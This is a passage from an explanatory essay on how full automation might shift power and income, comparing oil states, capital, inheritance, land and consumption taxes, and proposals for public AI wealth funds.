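Drago and Laine expect incentives to matter most in the long run, although they don't think incentives decide everything, because cultures and institutions change slowly. One of their examples is the change from bronze to iron weapons. Bronze was so scarce that only a small elite could fight with it, but iron could arm much of the population, and power and wealth became less concentrated.

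*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that most people might lose influence this way, but doubts that everyone would. Even without wages, some people would still own the machines and receive their income. If the law let AI systems earn money, people could tax those earnings at more than 50%. Presidents and company bosses would also have AI advisers that, if honest, could warn them they were losing control. The essay guesses that a future in which obedient AI leaves everyone powerless is about a tenth as likely as one in which a few people hold nearly all the power. In both futures, people who own no capital and run no government would have little power.

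### Do oil states show what would happen?

Some governments already get much of their revenue from sources other than their citizens' work. Drago and Laine report that oil provides about 75% of state revenue in Saudi Arabia and 30% in Norway. Company taxes provided 11.5% of the average rich country's revenue in 2022. Drago and Laine suggest watching whether taxes on AI companies push that share towards oil's share in oil states.

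Many scholars think that wealth from natural resources harms countries, a pattern known as the resource curse. According to Smith and Waldner's *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, researchers have argued for two decades that oil makes a state more likely to be autocratic, to be badly run and to have a civil war. But resource-rich countries vary enormously. Drago and Laine cite Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of two countries, each ruled by a single autocrat for decades.

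| | Oman | Equatorial Guinea |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly resource income per person, 1995–2014 | Just over $8,000 | Just over $8,000 |
| Child deaths per 1,000 births, 1971 | 159 | 263 |
| Child deaths per 1,000 births, 2010 | 9 | 109 |

Eibl and Hertog think that rulers in Oman and most other Gulf monarchies built welfare states because they feared revolts. Drago and Laine doubt that this fear would protect people from a ruler with advanced AI, who could spot a revolt early and use drones against it. Omanis became healthier and richer without gaining the power to choose their ruler, so losing political influence does not always make people poor. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) describes most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as living in abject poverty, which is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman.

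Norway is the best-known success. It invests its oil revenue in a public fund now worth over $2 trillion, or more than $390,000 per citizen, according to Prospect's *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*. But before anyone found oil there, Norway already had honest officials, an active press and a democracy that had been stable since 1905. A study that Drago and Laine cite found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, while those that were already fairly democratic did not.

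Several resource-rich countries besides Norway have succeeded. Torvik (2009), in *Why do some resource-abundant countries succeed while others do not?*, writes that for every Nigeria or Venezuela there is a Norway or a Botswana. The Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, also cites Australia, Canada and Chile. These cases are encouraging for established democracies, but about three-quarters of the world's people live under autocracies.

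Oil states are also an incomplete test. Norway gets about 70% of its state revenue from sources other than oil, and it still needs Norwegians as nurses, soldiers and tax inspectors. Because their oil will run out, oil states also have a reason to develop their people's skills that a state living off AI would not have. No democracy has yet existed without needing anything from most of its citizens.

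### Why redistribution might become easier

A vote counts the same whether or not the voter has a job. Pensioners don't work, yet politicians in many democracies are afraid to cut their pensions.

Trammell thinks that as long as democracy lasts, automation should make redistribution easier. Governments now hesitate to tax high earners heavily because they want people to work hard and start companies. That reason disappears if machines do the work. Voters also tend to see income from capital, especially inherited capital, as less deserved than wages.

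The cost could also become a very small share of output. Giving $10,000 a year to each of eight billion people would cost $80 trillion. That is 73% of what the world produces now, but it would be 7% of an economy ten times as large and 0.7% of one a hundred times as large. This is why Mowshowitz says a tiny tax could support everyone. But most of the output might come from a few countries, whose voters would have to agree to support foreigners.

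Garfinkel and Trammell agree that redistribution would be easy to carry out. Garfinkel thinks this gives the rich a stronger motive to end democracy, while Trammell thinks it gives voters a way to share the wealth. Which effect matters more depends on whether the rich could stop the vote, and so on who controls the police and army.

The link between taxes and votes may be weaker than pessimists think, and *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* questions whether it is crucial. Russia's tsars taxed peasants for centuries without giving them a vote, so a government's need for people's money isn't enough to produce democracy. Democracy might also survive if governments no longer needed that money.

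In a comment on Trammell's essay, Kulveit argues that people control the state by serving as its officials, soldiers and police, by voting, and by being able to revolt. He expects all of these protections to weaken at about the same time as labour's share of income falls. On this view, pensioners are safe today because the state still relies on people, many of whom have elderly parents or expect to retire themselves.

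Mowshowitz expects massive redistribution if voters keep real control of the government. If they lose that control, he thinks people without capital will depend on public or private charity and be unable to insist on it.

### Would only a global capital tax be enough?

Trammell and Patel argue that under full automation, essentially the only way to stop inequality from becoming extreme would be a worldwide tax on capital, with rates that rise steeply with the size of the fortune. In the earlier example of two families, one fortune grew by 8% a year and the other by 3.2%. A yearly tax of 4.4% on the faster-growing fortune alone would stop the gap from widening, as long as both families kept saving as before.

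Such a tax would slow growth. Suppose machines earn 10% a year and their owners reinvest 80% of what they receive. Capital then grows by 8% a year and is 47 times as large after 50 years. If the government took a quarter of the income and gave it to people without capital, who spent it all, growth would fall to 6% and capital would be 18 times as large after 50 years. The people receiving the money would still be better off, because without work or capital they would otherwise have nothing.

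The harder problem is that capital can move to wherever taxes are lowest. Investors can move it without shipping machines abroad, by building the next ones there. If two countries start with equal amounts of capital and one raises its tax, investors may send all their new investment to the other. The low-tax country would then have twice as much capital as the other after about eight years at a return of 5% a year, or about seven months at 100%. The move would be faster if machines wore out or became obsolete quickly.

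Trammell gives other reasons to expect more capital flight. A robot factory wouldn't need skilled workers nearby, so it could go almost anywhere. Eventually its owners might put it in international waters or in space, beyond any country's taxes.

Countries could agree on a common tax and punish those that undercut it. A 2010 US law, for example, threatened foreign banks with a 30% tax on payments from America if they failed to report their American customers, and Switzerland gave up much of its banking secrecy. But today's tax havens are small, whereas under full automation, a country that attracted most of the world's capital might soon outgrow the countries trying to punish it. Trammell has only a slight hope that AI will help governments catch cheats and make credible promises to one another.

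Mowshowitz is less worried about capital flight on Earth. Governments can forbid people to move capital abroad, and powerful countries can force weaker ones to cooperate. He doubts whether voters would still control the governments that had this power.

**Inheritance taxes.** Trammell especially favours taxing large inheritances and subsidising small ones, perhaps starting with a payment to every baby. He expects this to reduce saving by less than other capital taxes would, because people usually care less about their heirs' spending than about their own. He cites an estimate that about half of inherited wealth is money people meant to spend themselves but died before they could. Mowshowitz objects that the very rich might stop dying of old age, leaving no inheritances to tax. He adds that people would go to great lengths to avoid an inheritance tax that had to raise a lot of money.

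**Spending requirements.** A government could also make rich people spend a minimum share of their income, much as American foundations have to spend a share of their assets. If both families had to spend 60% of their income, the gap between them after 50 years would be about 1.5 to one instead of almost ten to one. But the thriftier family would have £7 million instead of £47 million, so there would be much less capital. Mowshowitz also expects enormous waste, and thinks "spending" would be hard to define, since a billionaire could count a research laboratory as spending by calling it a hobby.

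**Taxes on land and natural resources.** A land tax doesn't reduce the amount of land, and owners can't move their land abroad to avoid it. But if an acre earns $100 a year and the tax is $101, nobody will want to own the acre. A tax on all natural resources therefore can't raise more than those resources earn, which is about 5% of world income. Trammell accepts that the figure is higher if it includes city land, whose value comes from being near other people.

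Five per cent of today's world output is about $690 per person a year. If output grew a hundredfold, the same 5% would be about $69,000. A resource tax could therefore end poverty in a very rich world, if governments shared the revenue across borders. It would do little about inequality, because the other 95% would still go to the owners of everything else.

### Would taxing capital hurt workers?

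Albrecht replies that until labour becomes worthless, taxing capital can hurt the workers it is supposed to help. Savers in his model stop investing when their return falls below a minimum, so a tax leads to fewer machines. The remaining machines earn more before tax, which restores the owners' return, but workers have less equipment and their wages fall.

The output formula from the earlier wage example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose savers want 3% a year, machines lose 12% of their value each year, and the government takes half of what owners earn after that loss. Machines must then earn 6% before tax instead of 3%. The table shows the results once the amount of capital has adjusted.

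| Elasticity of substitution | Wage without the tax | Wage with the tax | Wage plus all the tax revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 1.71 | 1.16 | 1.47 |

When machines are poor substitutes for workers, the capital tax lowers the wage by 5%, and giving workers the revenue almost makes up for it. When machines are good substitutes, the wage falls by 32%, and workers end up 14% worse off even if they receive all the revenue. This supports Albrecht's main point that the same easy substitution that worsens inequality also makes a capital tax more harmful to workers.

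The harm would take years to appear. In the second row, the tax would at first raise workers' total income by 29%, because the machines would already exist. The loss would come later, as machines wore out and owners didn't replace them. A politician facing an election might therefore find the tax very tempting.

A global agreement wouldn't solve the problem, because savers who couldn't avoid the tax by moving abroad could still avoid it by saving less. But Albrecht acknowledges that assuming savers require a fixed minimum return is a simplification. If rich people kept saving at lower returns, perhaps because they wanted power or had more money than they could spend, they would bear more of the tax themselves.

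The tax makes workers poorer, but it also makes incomes more equal. In the second row, owners' after-tax income falls by about two-thirds. That trade-off might be acceptable to someone who cares mainly about limiting the political power of the rich, but not to someone who cares mainly about workers' living standards.

### Taxing what people spend

Some economists would tax consumption instead of capital. Mowshowitz reports economist Tom Holden's argument that taking capital hurts investment. Albrecht cites Basil Halperin's point that a government could still tax consumption or land if wages disappeared.

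A flat consumption tax treats spending now and spending later equally, while a tax on investment income penalises saving more the longer the money is invested. Suppose someone with £100 can earn 10% a year. With a 20% tax on spending, they can buy £80 of goods now or about £9,400 of goods in 50 years, so waiting multiplies what they can buy by 117, just as it would without the tax. A 20% tax on investment income would instead reduce their return to 8% a year and leave them with about £4,700 after 50 years.

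In a note added to the essay in January 2026, Trammell agreed that a flat consumption tax, with the revenue shared equally, would not distort saving in a simple economy where capital does all the work. But the tax would still let ownership become completely concentrated. The thriftier of the two families spends 20% of its income, so it would pay 4% of its income in tax, while the other would pay 12%. An owner who reinvested everything would pay no tax until they spent the money.

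A consumption tax could charge big spenders a higher rate, but the rich might delay spending until a friendlier government cut the rate. And if AI systems could own property, a consumption tax might collect little from them.

### Which policies fit partial and full automation?

While people's work still matters, wages remain the main thing to tax, and governments can also raise wages through education and subsidies. The immediate risk is that automation moves income from workers to owners, who usually pay lower tax rates. Suppose workers receive £60 of a £100 economy and pay 40% tax, while owners receive £40 and pay 20%. The government collects £32. If automation raises output to £120 and each group receives £60, the government collects £36, so revenue grows by 12.5% while output grows by 20%.

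*AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) models the European Union and finds that automation raises tax receipts, but by less than it raises output, and is unlikely to relieve strained public finances. The result depends heavily on how much public services expand as the economy grows.

Workers' pay can rise while their share of income falls, as in the early part of Korinek and Suh's example. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that all twelve industrialised economies it examined have a labour share above the level that would maximise wages.

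| Policy | While work still matters | Under full automation |
|---|---|---|
| Wage taxes | Raise most of the money | Raise little or nothing |
| Education and wage subsidies | Can raise pay | Do little for incomes |
| Capital taxes | Can reduce wages | Slow growth, but support people without capital and limit large fortunes |
| Flat consumption taxes | Don't discourage saving, but make work less rewarding | Can support everyone, but let ownership concentrate |
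| Land and resource taxes | Do little harm, but raise limited sums | Can prevent poverty if output is large enough, but not extreme inequality |

Albrecht's argument is therefore more persuasive for the next few years, while Trammell and Patel's is more persuasive for an economy that no longer needs workers. Land and consumption taxes are the safest choices for a government that doesn't know how far automation will go.

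Waiting for certainty could also be a mistake. Under the token-tax proposal, governments would pass a tax on AI use while they still have a reason to care about citizens. A heavy capital tax could hurt wages if it came too early, or fail to protect democracy if it came too late. As a compromise, governments could pass a law now that raises capital taxes only if labour's share of income falls below a set level. But investors would anticipate the increase, and a later government could repeal the law.

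### Could the public own part of AI?

Governments can also take shares in companies instead of taxing their profits each year. In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a one-time 50% tax on large American AI companies, payable in shares. Common Dreams' *Sanders Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Would Give US Public 'Direct Ownership Stake'* reports his argument that the public should share the wealth because AI is built on humanity's accumulated knowledge and work. The shares would go into a fund that paid dividends and supported housing and other public needs, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026).

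*Silicon Valley Socialism* (Cameron, 2026) notes that Sanders's fund would be worth about $7 trillion. That is about $20,600 for each of 340 million Americans. If the government spent 3% a year, the most Norway allows from its own fund, each person would get about $620. The same rule gives Norwegians about $11,700 each. At today's share prices, Sanders's fund therefore couldn't replace wages. It would pay much more if AI companies took over most of the economy, which is when people would need the money.

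A one-time tax on existing shares discourages investment less than a yearly tax does, because owners can't avoid it by saving less afterwards. This is true only if investors believe the government won't repeat the tax, and a government that had just taken half of an industry might struggle to convince them.

Others have made similar proposals.

- In February 2025 President Donald Trump ordered officials to plan a national wealth fund within 90 days. They had released no details by June 2026, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' AI Wealth Fund Bill Shows That He Doesn't Understand AI* (2026).
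- That month Trump said he would meet AI executives to discuss giving something back to the public. Prospect reports that his government has also bought into Intel, US Steel and other companies, the main step towards public ownership that it has actually taken.
- Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Greg Casar called for new taxes on AI to fund jobs programmes and healthcare.
- In Britain, the member of parliament Liam Byrne (2026), in *A Piece of the Machine*, proposed a National AI Dividend Fund.

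An AI wealth fund seems popular. Tilo (2026), in *AI wealth fund proposal wins major support as corporate trust collapses*, reports that most Americans in a poll thought AI companies should hand over half of their stock. But Norway built its fund from an oil surplus, while the American government spends more than it collects. Economists on the left and right have warned that Trump's fund would therefore add to the national debt. Taking shares as a tax, as Sanders proposes, would avoid that.

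Anthropic has voluntarily pledged 5% of its shares, worth about $75 billion, to a public benefit fund, which is a tenth of what Sanders would take from the company. Companies can also change such promises. OpenAI's founders designed the company to share profits above a certain level with the world, but Drago and Laine wrote in 2025 that it was restructuring to remove such limits.

A public fund can spread income while concentrating power. Sanders would give the government voting shares and as many board seats as a company's other owners have, so that it could block decisions it thought harmful. A president who controlled those votes could use them against opponents. Reason points out that Vladimir Putin is draining Russia's national fund to pay for the war in Ukraine, and that even Alaska's government takes money from the state's $86 billion fund, which makes residents' yearly payments unpredictable.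 A government funded by AI dividends would also depend less on its citizens, as governments funded by oil do.

Giving shares directly to people would avoid concentrating shareholder votes. Trammell thinks the main reason to keep private property under full automation is to spread power along with income. If only income mattered, the state could own all the capital and share the proceeds equally. But people who received shares could sell them, and without wages they could never earn enough to buy them back. Trammell therefore suggests the law might have to limit how quickly people spend their capital.
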